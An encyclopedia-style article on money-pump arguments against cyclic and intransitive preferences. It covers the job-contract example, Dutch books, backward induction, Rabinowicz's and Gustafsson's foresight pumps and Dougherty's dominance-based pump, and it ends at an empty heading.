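# Money-pump arguments against intransitive preferences, and what they show about artificial agents

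## Transitive, intransitive and cyclic preferences

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, a money-pump argument is meant to show that preferences that break some rule of consistency are irrational. It describes a series of offers through which an agent with such preferences, doing what it prefers at each step, ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The best-known target is cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers and economists have argued about these cycles since the 1950s. People who study advanced AI now use the argument too, hoping to predict the preferences of very capable machines.

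### Comparing two options

An agent *strictly prefers* X to Y when it ranks X above Y, so that it would choose X if it had only the two to choose from. It is *indifferent* when it ranks them as equally good. There is a less familiar possibility, the *preferential gap*, where the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of this style of reasoning, builds all of these from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", which decision theorists write ≿:

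- The agent strictly prefers X to Y (written X ≻ Y) if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold.
- The agent has a preferential gap between X and Y if neither holds.

Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. They differ in how the agent responds to a small change. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the orange as soon as the apple costs a cent more. But in Sartre's case of a man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, a slightly higher or lower army wage does not settle the matter. Gustafsson defines a *souring* of an option as a version that is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about. He counts the agent as indifferent between two options if even the tiniest souring would create a preference, and as having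 a gap if the lack of preference survives at least some sourings. He acknowledges that this distinction is a stipulation.

### Three job contracts

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives the example that most of the literature goes back to, and Gustafsson opens his book by retelling it. In the example, a university department has three contracts it could give to one candidate.

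| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate cares about both rank and salary. When two salaries are only $500 apart, the difference seems too small to matter, so the candidate prefers the job with the higher rank. When they are $1,000 apart, the candidate prefers the job with the higher salary. The candidate therefore prefers A to B and B to C for their rank, but C to A for its salary.

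A− is contract A minus a small payment, say $20. The candidate prefers A to A−. The candidate also prefers A− to B, provided that a difference of $520 still counts as small, and prefers C to A−, since the payment widens the gap in money between C and A.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other, which rules out preferential gaps. *Transitivity* requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. *Acyclicity* requires that no chain of strict preferences return to its start. The candidate satisfies completeness by having a definite view on every pair, but violates acyclicity by strictly preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences also violate transitivity. The candidate ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so transitivity requires ranking A at least as high as C. But strictly preferring C to A means, by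 definition, not ranking A at least as high as C.

The same step works for a cycle of any length, so every cyclic preference is intransitive, but some intransitive preferences are not cyclic. Gustafsson gives an example from a 1956 paper by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which a coffee drinker cares only about taste. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences violate transitivity because one lump is at least as good as two, and two are at least as good as three, yet one is worse than three. They are not cyclic, because a cycle needs a closed chain of strict preferences and the drinker has only one. Acyclicity is therefore a weaker requirement than transitivity, and an argument against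 all cyclic preferences does not rule out the coffee drinker's.

A cycle also has to exist at one time. If the candidate prefers A to C in March and C to A in April, he may simply have changed his mind. Davidson and colleagues saw that this makes it hard to infer preferences from behaviour. The candidate has to make the three pairwise choices one after another, and each could reflect a transitive ranking that he held only at that moment. If a preference were just a particular choice, nobody could establish how a person ranks more than two things. So they took preferences to be dispositions that last over some period, with choices as evidence for them, and they would withdraw the charge of irrationality if they learned that the candidate had changed his mind between choices. Gustafsson also treats a preference as a disposition, in his case a disposition to rank two options a certain way if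 one compared them. On his view, a person can have complete preferences without already having an opinion on every conceivable pair, much as a pocket calculator need not store every sum it can work out.

### Where cycles come from

The candidate's cycle comes from two criteria and a threshold at which one overrides the other. With three criteria, a cycle can arise without a threshold. Suppose an agent compares jobs X, Y and Z in pairs by rank, salary and city, and prefers whichever job is better on at least two of these criteria.

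| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | X | Y | Z |
| Salary | Y | Z | X |
| City | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on rank and city, Y beats Z on rank and salary, and Z beats X on salary and city. Each criterion alone gives a transitive ranking, and the cycle appears only when the agent prefers whichever option wins on more criteria. Gustafsson credits an example of this form to Kenneth May, who published it in 1954.

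Majority voting can produce the same cycle. If three equal groups of voters replace the three criteria, two-thirds of the electorate prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785. The majority preference is cyclic even though each voter's preferences are transitive. An individual can also acquire such a cycle. Gustafsson imagines a dedicated democrat who prefers whatever most people prefer, and who therefore has the same cyclic preferences as the electorate.

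Differences too small to notice can also produce a cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker prefers less sugar, for health reasons, whenever two cups taste the same. This person then prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three, but prefers three lumps to one because the difference in sweetness is now noticeable. The contract example is similar. In both cases, one consideration determines preferences between options that are close together and another determines preferences between options that are far apart, so a series of small improvements can lead to a worse outcome overall.

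Preferences based on the chance of winning can also be cyclic. Suppose three dice each have three numbers, with each number on two faces. The first die has 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A gambler who always prefers the die more likely to win therefore has cyclic preferences, without having made any mistake about the odds.

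The most serious example on Gustafsson's list comes from population ethics, where philosophers compare possible worlds with different numbers of people in them. The first world has a large population whose lives are all excellent. The second adds very many people whose lives are only just worth living, and leaves the original people as well off as before. Many readers think the second world is better, or at least prefer it. The third world has the same people as the second, but all of their lives are barely worth living, at a level slightly above that of the worst-off in the second, and total well-being is higher. Many prefer the third world to the second, yet they also prefer the first to the third, which completes a cycle. This is the Mere-Addition Paradox, which Derek Parfit and Jefferson McMahan discussed in the early 1980s. People form these preferences by thinking hard about each comparison,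 so the cycle is difficult to attribute to carelessness.

That is true, to some degree, of the whole list. Davidson and colleagues grant that the candidate's reasons for each of the three comparisons may be good. They claim that no reasons could justify holding all three preferences together, and that claim needs an argument.

### Expected utility theory

The question matters partly because the standard theory of rational choice does not allow cyclic preferences. According to *expected utility theory*, an agent has a utility function *u* that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. In symbols, X ≿ Y exactly when Σ *u*(o)·*p*X(o) ≥ Σ *u*(o)·*p*Y(o), where *p*X(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X and the sums run over all outcomes. If an agent's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 6 and 0, a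 coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 5 to it, so it prefers the middle one for certain. Since the theory assigns every option a single number, preferences must follow the order of the numbers. The candidate's preferences would require *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible. The preferences of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste do not fit the theory either, because one and two lumps would need equal utilities, as would two and three, while one and three would need different ones. For options with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory follows from completeness, transitivity and two further axioms about risk. *Independence* says, roughly, that mixing two options with the same third one does not change which is better. *Continuity* says, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it could not be outweighed. Because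 the theory is derived partly from transitivity, defenders of transitivity would like a reason for it that does not already assume the theory.

### The origin of the argument, and Dutch books

Davidson and colleagues first propose that a choice is rational when the agent prefers no other available option to the one chosen. Their candidate cannot choose rationally among all three contracts, because whichever he picks, he prefers another. They introduce money only after making this argument, with a department head who has heard about these preferences and sells the candidate one exchange after another at $25 each (Gustafsson's dean charges $20). They credit the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

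They may not have meant this as a money-pump argument in the modern sense. Their story ends as the department head proposes the exchange that would return the candidate to where he began, and Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether they wanted to show that he pays for what he could have had for free. They may only have wanted to illustrate that he would regret any choice he made. The term "money pump" dates from a 1965 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips. Gustafsson requires more of a money-pump argument than the 1955 story provides. He says it has to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks the rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. Without this foreknowledge, the loss might show only that the exploiter knew more than the victim.

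Money pumps are closely related to *Dutch books*, and some writers use the second name for both. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets, bought or sold at prices the agent finds acceptable, that guarantees the agent a net loss. It exploits inconsistencies in the agent's probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.51 that a statement is true and to degree 0.51 that it is false, when the two should add up to 1. If the agent pays according to these beliefs, it will give 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the agent pays $1.02 and gets back $1.

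This agent's preferences among outcomes are sound, since it wants more money rather than less. Its fault lies in the probabilities it assigns. The candidate with the three contracts need not assign any probabilities, because the outcome of each contract is certain. The two cases also differ in timing. In the simplest Dutch book, the bookmaker can sell both bets at the same time, but the usual money pump is a sequence of offers, which an agent can think about before accepting the first.

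Hájek points out that it proves nothing to show that everyone who breaks a rule is open to a sure loss, unless at least some of those who keep the rule are safe. For Dutch books, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently met this requirement in 1955 by proving that no Dutch book exists against betting prices that obey the laws of probability. Money-pump arguments for transitivity must meet the same requirement, and Gustafsson accepts this. He argues that agents who conform to expected utility theory and look ahead escape exploitation even when the offers never end. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) objects more broadly to both kinds of argument, holding that it is a mistake to judge beliefs or preferences by the losses they lead to.

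## How the standard money pump works

In Gustafsson's version of the story, the candidate begins in the dean's office with contract A, the full professorship at $5,000. The dean offers to swap it for C for $20, and the candidate accepts because C pays much more. The dean then offers B for another $20, and the candidate accepts because B carries a higher rank than C for only slightly less money. Finally, the dean offers A for $20, and the candidate accepts for the same reason. The candidate now holds the contract he started with and has $60 less, while the dean has B and C back and has given up nothing for the money.

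The trades are easier to follow if the candidate treats each payment as a cut in his first year's salary. The figures below for each trade include everything he has paid up to and including that trade.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Difference in salary | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A at $5,000 | C at $5,980 | $980 | Salary |
| 2 | C at $5,980 | B at $5,460 | $520 | Rank |
| 3 | B at $5,460 | A at $4,940 | $520 | Rank |

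He makes all three trades as long as he counts $980 as a large difference and $520 as a small one. The dean could also have started with B or C, because the preferences form a cycle. Davidson and colleagues start their candidate with the assistant professorship and move him through the cycle in the same direction.

### A version with one payment

The pump works even if the dean charges only for the last trade. In this minimal version, which Gustafsson also gives, the candidate swaps A for C and C for B for free, because he prefers C to A and B to C. He then pays for the third swap, from B to A−, because he prefers A− to B. He ends up with A− when he could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

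This version needs an assumption about only one price, namely that the candidate prefers A to A− and A− to B. The payment need not be money, since anything that makes A worse for the candidate would do. Gustafsson thinks it is not irrational to give away money that one does not care about having.

Burros objected in 1974 that a money pump might cost an agent with cyclic preferences only a negligible sum. Gustafsson, following Frederic Schick, replies that the size of the loss is irrelevant, because paying any amount for something the agent could have kept for free is exploitation, and the exploitation itself is the sign of irrationality.

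### How much the candidate would pay

Both versions assume that the candidate would pay something to get what he prefers. Gustafsson calls this assumption *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*: if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, there is some souring X− of X such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. The agent would therefore give up at least a little to get X instead of Y. Without this assumption, an agent could have cyclic preferences and never lose anything, because it would refuse to pay for any exchange.

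A margin might be missing because money comes in whole units. If the candidate's preference for A over B were worth less than a cent to him, the dean would have no A− to offer. Gustafsson's solution is for the dean to offer to swap B for a lottery that usually gives A but has a small chance of giving A minus a cent. If the candidate prefers this lottery to B, he will sometimes lose a cent, and the dean risks nothing.

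The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that there is also a limit to how small a probability anyone can produce by a physical method. If an agent's preferences were too slight for it to accept even the least likely payment that anyone could arrange, it would go round the cycle for free whenever it had the chance, and nobody could make money from it. The post concedes that probably nothing follows from this, because such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between all three options. That seems right, since any real cost of trading would stop either agent.

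The candidate's margins are much larger. Suppose that salary starts to override rank when the difference reaches $750. C pays $1,000 more than A, so the candidate would pay up to $250 to trade A for C. B pays $500 less than C, so he would give up almost $250 more for B's higher rank, and likewise for A over B. He refuses any trade that costs more than its margin, so the most the dean can take in one round is the sum of the three margins, almost $750. In the version with one payment, the most the dean can take is the margin between A and B, almost $250.

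If the threshold is *t* dollars, somewhere between 500 and 1,000, the three margins are 1,000 − *t*, *t* − 500 and *t* − 500, which add up to *t*. A candidate who is less willing to let salary override rank would therefore lose more in a round, up to about $900 with a threshold of $900, compared with about $600 with a threshold of $600.

The preferences also have to survive the payments that the candidate has already made. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, writes this condition as a chain. For one round of the contracts at $20 a trade, it is:

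A − $60 ≻ B − $40 ≻ C − $20 ≻ A

The original cycle does not guarantee this, because it includes only the candidate's preferences between the contracts before he has paid anything. A second round extends the chain to six payments, and *k* rounds extend it to 3*k*. If the candidate considers only the difference between two salaries, his earlier payments don't affect his choices, because they reduce both salaries equally. He would then lose $60 in every round, and 83 rounds would cost him $4,980, almost a full year's salary under contract A.

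But a person who had lost that much would probably care more about money than before. If his threshold fell to $510, he would stop the pump by refusing to pay $20 to move from C to B, because the resulting difference of $520 would now count as large. A pump that runs until the agent is ruined therefore requires a strong assumption about the agent's preferences as it gets poorer. The version with one payment avoids most of this difficulty.

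### Changes of mind and hidden information

The candidate's preferences must also stay fixed during the trades. The dean could make $40 from someone without cyclic preferences who changed his mind, by charging him to swap A for C and later to swap back. His loss would not be the result of cyclic preferences.

Several writers, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, object that agents must be free to revise their preferences. Gustafsson agrees that revising them is not irrational. But if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, he says, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. Sven Ove Hansson suggests instead that each new offer might change the agent's preferences. Gustafsson answers by assuming that the agent knows about all the offers in advance.

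Foreknowledge also matters because an exploiter who knows more than the agent can profit even when the agent's preferences are transitive. Suppose a candidate ranks B above A, and the dean knows that the university is about to cut the salaries of associate professors. The dean sells him B for $20 and, after the news comes out, sells him A for another $20. Rabinowicz therefore requires the agent to know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan if there is one.

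The usual story does not meet this requirement, because the dean reveals his offers one at a time. He could meet it by giving the candidate a written list of all three offers at the start. But the candidate would still lose if he used *myopic choice*, which means treating each offer as if it were the only choice he would ever make. When the dean offers him C for $20, he ignores the later offers on the list, compares C − $20 with A, and prefers C − $20. The standard pump therefore works on a myopic agent even if the dean hides nothing.

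### Choosing a plan

An agent can take later offers into account and still lose money. An agent that uses *naive choice* considers all the available plans and starts on one with an acceptable outcome, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses "naïve" and "myopic" for the same approach, but Gustafsson separates them because only the naive agent considers where a whole series of choices could lead.

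The encyclopedia illustrates naive choice with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He can order his crew to tie him to the mast, or he can sail past unrestrained and later either stay with the sirens or continue home. A naive Ulysses chooses not to be tied up because the plan he likes best is to hear the song unrestrained and then sail home, but he overlooks that the song will change his preferences and make him stay. The candidate's preferences do not change, so if naive choice leads him to a bad outcome, it must be for a different reason.

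In the version with one payment, the candidate has four possible plans:

- Refuse the first offer and keep A.
- Accept the first offer and stop at C.
- Accept the first two offers and stop at B.
- Accept all three offers and end with A−.

To choose a plan, a naive candidate has to choose among A, A−, B and C all at once. Davidson and colleagues' rule permits choosing an option only if one prefers no other to it, which rules out all four. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *vicious* if the agent cannot make a rational choice from the whole set of options, and *benign* if it can. The distinction matters for a naive candidate, who needs some way of choosing from the whole set, but not for a myopic one, who only ever chooses between two contracts.

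The same problem arises in voting theory when majority preferences are cyclic. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, survey rules for choosing a winner in such cases. Gustafsson uses one called the *Uncovered-Choice Rule*. It permits an agent to choose X unless there is an available option Y that meets two conditions:

- The agent prefers Y to X.
- The agent also prefers Y to every available option that is worse than X.

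When Y meets both conditions, it *covers* X. *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Nicholas Miller about majority votes without ties. The candidate's case also has no ties, because he strictly prefers one option in every pair. In the table below, one option "beats" another if he prefers it.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Does another option cover it? |
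|---|---|---|---|
| A | A− and B | C | No: C does not beat B |
| B | C | A and A− | No: neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | A and A− | B | No: B beats neither A nor A− |
| A− | B | A and C | Yes: A beats both A− and B |

The rule permits A, B and C and excludes only A−. This is sensible, because the candidate should not plan to pay for A when another plan gives him A for free. Gustafsson notes that an earlier rule, from Thomas Schwartz, would also permit A−.

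Even with the Uncovered-Choice Rule, the naive candidate can end up paying. Suppose he plans to end with B, which the rule permits, and accepts the first two swaps. The dean then offers him A− in exchange for B. He had planned to refuse, but a naive agent chooses again at each offer from the outcomes it can still reach, and only A− and B are left. At the start, the rule excluded only A−, because A covered it, but he can no longer get A for free. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts the swap and pays.

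A different rule does not necessarily help. Copeland's rule, another in the survey, chooses the options that beat the most others. It permits A and C, which beat two options each, and excludes B. Suppose the candidate aims for C and accepts the first swap. When the dean offers him B, the outcomes he can still reach are C, B and A−. He prefers C to A−, A− to B, and B to C, so these three also form a cycle. Brandt and colleagues point out that if a rule always permits at least one option and does not favour any option because of its name, it must permit all three members of such a cycle. The candidate may therefore accept B, and once he has B he will pay for A−.

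He might also have kept A or stopped at C. A naive candidate may therefore take the loss but doesn't have to, whereas a myopic candidate must accept every trade, given his preferences. The standard pump shows that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money if it ignores later offers, or if it makes plans without predicting its own later choices. Gustafsson does not find this version very convincing as an argument against the preferences themselves, because a candidate who knew about the later offers could foresee that some of the trades were not in his interest.

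## Whether an agent that looks ahead can be pumped

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that nobody has to behave like the candidate in the dean's office. A person who sees where a series of trades is heading can refuse one and stop the pump. In Schick's words, he "need not act as if he wore blinders". If only people who fail to look ahead lose money through cyclic preferences, the fault may lie in that failure rather than in the preferences.

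Many philosophers came to agree that an agent who looks ahead can't be pumped. Rabinowicz did too until the autumn of 1997, when he found a pump that works on such an agent. The later debate is mostly about how strong the assumptions behind such a pump must be.

### Backward induction in the standard pump

The usual way to make "looking ahead" precise is *backward induction*. The agent works out what it would choose at the last decision, uses that prediction at the decision before, and continues back to the first. To do this, the agent has to know which offers are coming, and expect that its preferences will stay the same and that it will act on them.

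In the version with one payment, the dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and any refusal ends the offers. The candidate starts from the end:

- If he held B and the dean offered A−, he would accept, because he prefers A− to B.
- If he held C and the dean offered B, accepting would therefore leave him with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse.
- He now holds A, and the dean offers C. He knows that he would refuse the next trade and keep C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

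He makes one trade, from A to C, which he prefers to A, and loses nothing. He can therefore avoid being pumped without refusing every offer, though Schick's remark might suggest otherwise. His refusal of B is odd, because he prefers B to C and could have it for free. He refuses it because he knows that if he took B, he would go on to pay for A−.

When the candidate considers the last offer, he compares only A− and B, and ignores the fact that he once held A for free. This reasoning applies *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters to a choice. Gustafsson assumes this principle when he applies backward induction to money pumps, and defends it separately.

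The result is much the same if the dean charges $20 for every trade. When the dean offers B, the candidate is choosing between C − $20 and A − $60, so he stops at C. He has paid $20, but for a contract he prefers to his old one.

Rabinowicz shows that an agent with cyclic preferences cannot be pumped if it uses backward induction and a refusal ends the offers. This holds for cycles of any length and for any number of rounds. The agent correctly predicts where accepting the first trade will lead and accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has, so it cannot end up with something it likes less than what it started with.

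### Repeating the offers

The candidate escapes the standard pump because the dean gives up after a refusal. In the pump that Rabinowicz published in 2000, the dean is persistent and repeats any offer the candidate refuses. He makes three offers in all, and each depends only on which contract the candidate holds: C for A, B for C, or A− for B.

The candidate could face the last offer in four situations. In each of them he would accept, because he prefers what the dean is offering and there are no later offers.

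| First two answers | He holds | Last offer | He would end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | B | A− | A− |
| Accept, refuse | C | B | B |
| Refuse, accept | C | B | B |
| Refuse, refuse | A | C | C |

He can now work out his second answer. Suppose he accepted the first offer and holds C. If he accepts B, he will end with A−, and if he refuses, he will end with B. He prefers A− to B, so he will accept. Suppose instead that he refused the first offer and still holds A. If he accepts C, he will end with B, and if he refuses, he will end with C. He prefers B to C, so he will accept.

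He accepts the first offer because accepting will lead to A− and refusing will lead to B. He makes all three trades and pays for the contract he started with, even though he foresaw every step.

He could have kept A by refusing three times. But he knows that he would not refuse the third time, since he would then be choosing simply between A and C. If he refuses only once, he stays in the cycle and finishes one trade earlier, always with something he likes less.

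Rabinowicz uses this observation to prove the result for any number of offers. If the candidate will accept all *m* offers still to come, then accepting the present one means *m* + 1 more trades, and refusing it means *m*. The extra trade moves him one step along the cycle to something he prefers, so he accepts the present offer too. At $20 a trade, thirty offers would cost him $600, provided that the payments never reverse his preferences. The argument works whether the cycle is vicious or benign, because he only ever compares two outcomes.

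### Trusting oneself after a mistake

Backward induction requires the candidate to predict what he would do in situations he could get into only by choosing irrationally. Ken Binmore and other game theorists questioned this in the 1980s. According to backward induction, the candidate should accept the dean's first offer. If he has refused it, he has already made a mistake, and he may wonder whether he will make another. He might also in fact be more likely to make one, if irrational choices can become a habit.

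This doubt can stop the pump. Gustafsson describes an agent who predicts that he would end up with C if he accepted the first offer and with B if he refused it. The candidate might predict this if he thought that, once he had C, he would refuse B both times. The second refusal would be irrational, because he could then have B for free and no further offers would follow. He also thinks that if he refused the first offer, he would choose sensibly from then on and end up with B. Since he prefers B to C, he should refuse the first offer.

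These predictions are consistent. If the candidate should refuse, then accepting would be a mistake, and the only foolish behaviour he predicts comes after that mistake. To rule the predictions out, a defender of the pump would have to say that a rational agent must trust its own rationality even after it has chosen irrationally, a claim Gustafsson finds implausible.

Rabinowicz replied to this kind of worry by arguing that, in a short pump, an agent that started out with a firm belief in its own rationality could treat one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty answers that this does not cover agents whose belief is weaker, since one mistake may be enough to shake their confidence. Even a fairly confident agent might think that two mistakes in a row were too much of a coincidence and conclude that it was disposed to choose badly.

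If Dougherty is right, the repeated offers work on candidates who are sure of themselves but may fail on unsure candidates with the same preferences between the contracts. That would seriously weaken an argument meant to show that the preferences themselves are irrational.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this difficulty by changing the order of the offers. The candidate starts with A, and the dean tells him what will happen:

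1. He can pay $20 to keep A, which leaves him with A−, and there will be no more offers.
2. If he does not pay, he can swap A for B, and there will be no more offers.
3. If he turns that down too, he can either swap A for C or keep A.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second, he would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between A− and B. He prefers A−, so he pays the $20.

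He could have kept A at its full salary by refusing all three offers. But he knows he would accept C, and that this would lead him to take B before the dean offered C. In effect, he pays $20 to stop himself from giving up his full professorship, which is a good bargain given what he would do later.

In the standard pump, the dean offers C, B and A− in that order, and the candidate can end the series by refusing. Here the order is A−, B and C, and he can end the series early only by accepting. Schick's advice to turn down an offer doesn't help, because the dean then makes the next one.

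Rabinowicz had come close to this arrangement in 2001. In his version, an agent would get A plus a bonus if it turned down A, B and C in turn, but backward induction leads it to take plain A at once. The agent misses the bonus but loses nothing that it had. Rabinowicz thought at the time that actual exploitation would need a more complicated series of offers. The 2020 pump exploits the agent by replacing the missed bonus at the end with a payment at the start.

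The pump also works for longer cycles. Suppose an agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and so on up to Xₙ, which it prefers to X₁. It starts with X₁, and the exploiter invites it to pay a little to keep X₁. If it refuses, the exploiter offers X₂, X₃ and the rest in order until it accepts one. The agent would accept Xₙ if it got that far, but it would accept the option before Xₙ first, and so on back to X₂. It therefore expects to end up with X₂ if it doesn't pay. Since it prefers keeping X₁ and making the small payment to having X₂, it pays at once.

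Some decision theorists object that the payment is not a sign of irrationality, because the candidate cannot secure A when he makes his first choice. He would end up with A only if his later self refused both B and C, and he cannot make that happen. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational, given the candidate's preferences, but says that the argument is directed at the preferences, not the payment. The candidate cannot rely on his later self to keep A only because that later self will have the same cyclic preferences.

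### Why this pump needs less trust

At each of the dean's three offers, backward induction prescribes accepting, which ends the problem. Decision theorists call a problem *BI-terminating* if the choice that backward induction prescribes always ends it. The repeated-offers pump is not BI-terminating, because the candidate faces another offer after accepting the first.

In the Upfront Money Pump, this feature allows Gustafsson and Rabinowicz to defend the payment without assuming that the candidate trusts himself after a mistake. They assume only that he remains rational in situations he can reach without an irrational choice, and that in those situations he trusts himself to be rational in any others of the same kind. The proof is by contradiction:

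- Suppose that it would be rational to refuse to pay. The candidate would then face the offer of B without having made any mistake, so he would still be rational and would still trust himself.
- Suppose that it would also be rational to refuse B. He would then face the offer of C without having made any mistake. He would take C, and he would have known this when he refused B. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition.
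- He would therefore take B. Since he can predict this when the dean asks for the $20, refusing to pay means getting B. But he prefers A− to B, so refusing to pay is irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

Refusing to pay is therefore irrational, and the candidate has to pay. The proof starts from the supposition that he refuses rationally and shows that this is impossible, so it doesn't depend on how he would behave after an irrational refusal.

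Gustafsson and Rabinowicz respond to the worry that paying is irrational too, which would leave the candidate with no rational choice. They reply that we can suppose without contradiction that paying is rational. It clearly is if the candidate expects that he would otherwise take B, and he may well expect that.

The same kind of proof does not work for the repeated offers. Suppose it is rational to refuse the dean's first offer. The candidate would then choose rationally afterwards and end with B. To reach a contradiction, the proof would have to show that accepting would have led to A−, which he prefers to B. But on this supposition accepting may be irrational, and the proof assumes nothing about what he does after an irrational choice. After accepting, he might have kept C, which he likes less than B.

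The remaining assumption is fairly weak. Rejecting it means saying that a candidate who has so far chosen rationally might still expect to choose irrationally at the next offer. That can happen to real people, but it would protect the candidate from the pump only by making him doubt his own rationality without evidence, which does little to defend his preferences.

### Paying a million dollars

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a *Ruinous Upfront Money Pump*, in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it already has. The pump works only if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred option costs one cent more than the other, however much the two options cost.

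The exploiter makes a long series of offers, and the agent can again end the series by accepting one. The last offer is C for one cent, which the agent would accept because it prefers that to keeping A for free. The offer before that is B for two cents, which the agent prefers to C for one cent. Going further back, the offers are A for three cents, C for four, and so on, with the price rising by a cent each time. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent refuses, the next offer is B for $1,000,000.01, which it would accept. The agent prefers A at one cent more, so it pays $1,000,000.02 immediately.

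There is one offer for every cent, or just over a hundred million in total, but the agent receives only the first. The problem is still BI-terminating, so the argument requires no more trust than before. With so many offers, the result is easier to prove by mathematical induction on their number.

The same method could take almost all of the job candidate's salary for the year. The dean could first offer to let him keep A for $4,999.98, which would leave him with two cents. If he refused, the dean would then offer B for $4,999.97, which would leave him with $500.03, or $500.01 more. If he still considers that difference small, he prefers the full professorship at two cents a year.

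Hardly anyone would keep cyclic preferences when about to lose his whole income, because he would start to care about $500. But this limits the loss without removing it. If the candidate's preferences remain cyclic only until he has paid, say, $1,000, the dean can start the series near $1,000. One-cent trades also leave more room for his preferences to shift than $20 trades do. A candidate whose threshold had fallen to $510 would refuse to pay $20 a trade, but he would still pay a cent.

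### Dougherty's pump

Dougherty had tried to do without backward induction altogether, six years before the Upfront Money Pump appeared. His pump requires an agent that can hold several of the options at once, which is not possible with full-time jobs, so he uses ice cream. Jones prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has one pint of each. A seller announces three trades, and he will offer each of them whatever she does about the others:

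1. She can give up a pint of vanilla and a small payment for a pint of strawberry.
2. She can give up a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate.
3. She can give up a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla.

If she accepts all three trades, she will have one pint of each flavour again, but less money. The table shows how her decision about the first trade affects what she ends up with. V, S and C stand for pints of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate.

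| What she does later | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both trades | V, S, C, less the payment | V, V, C |
| Accepts only the second | S, C, C, less the payment | V, C, C |
| Accepts only the third | V, S, S, less the payment | V, V, S |
| Refuses both trades | S, S, C, less the payment | V, S, C |

In every row, accepting gives her one more pint of strawberry, one less pint of vanilla, and a little less money. She prefers strawberry to vanilla even at that price, so whatever she does later, she does better by accepting. Decision theorists call accepting the *dominant* option. The same reasoning applies to the second and third trades, so she accepts all three.

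She would rather have refused all three offers, since that would have left her with the same ice cream and all of her money. But none of her decisions is a choice between accepting all three and refusing all three.

This argument does not require Jones to trust that she will be rational later, or even to predict what she will do. Dougherty's pump therefore avoids the objection to the repeated offers, but it depends on two other assumptions.

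The pump assumes, first, that her preferences between flavours do not depend on how much ice cream she already has. Dougherty gives the example of Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when he has one pint but transitive when he has at least two. Smith's preferences seem just as irrational, but the pump does not work on him, and Dougherty sees no way to extend it. The pump also fails against the candidate with the three contracts, who can hold only one job.

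The other assumption is that each decision has no causal effect on the others. Suppose accepting the first trade would cause Jones to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest. She would then be choosing between all the trades and none, so she should refuse. Dougherty thinks the decisions will be independent enough if Jones's choices do not change her preferences and she always chooses based only on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree. They say an irrational choice might affect her later reasoning, and she might then perversely refuse a trade just because she prefers to accept it.

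Dougherty presented his argument as a complement to the repeated offers. He argued that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited in some way if either backward induction or reasoning from dominance is legitimate. His argument has since become less important for agents that use backward induction, because the Upfront Money Pump covers indivisible options and needs no assumption about larger holdings. But Dougherty's pump still matters to anyone who rejects backward induction and accepts dominance.

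### What remains of the objection

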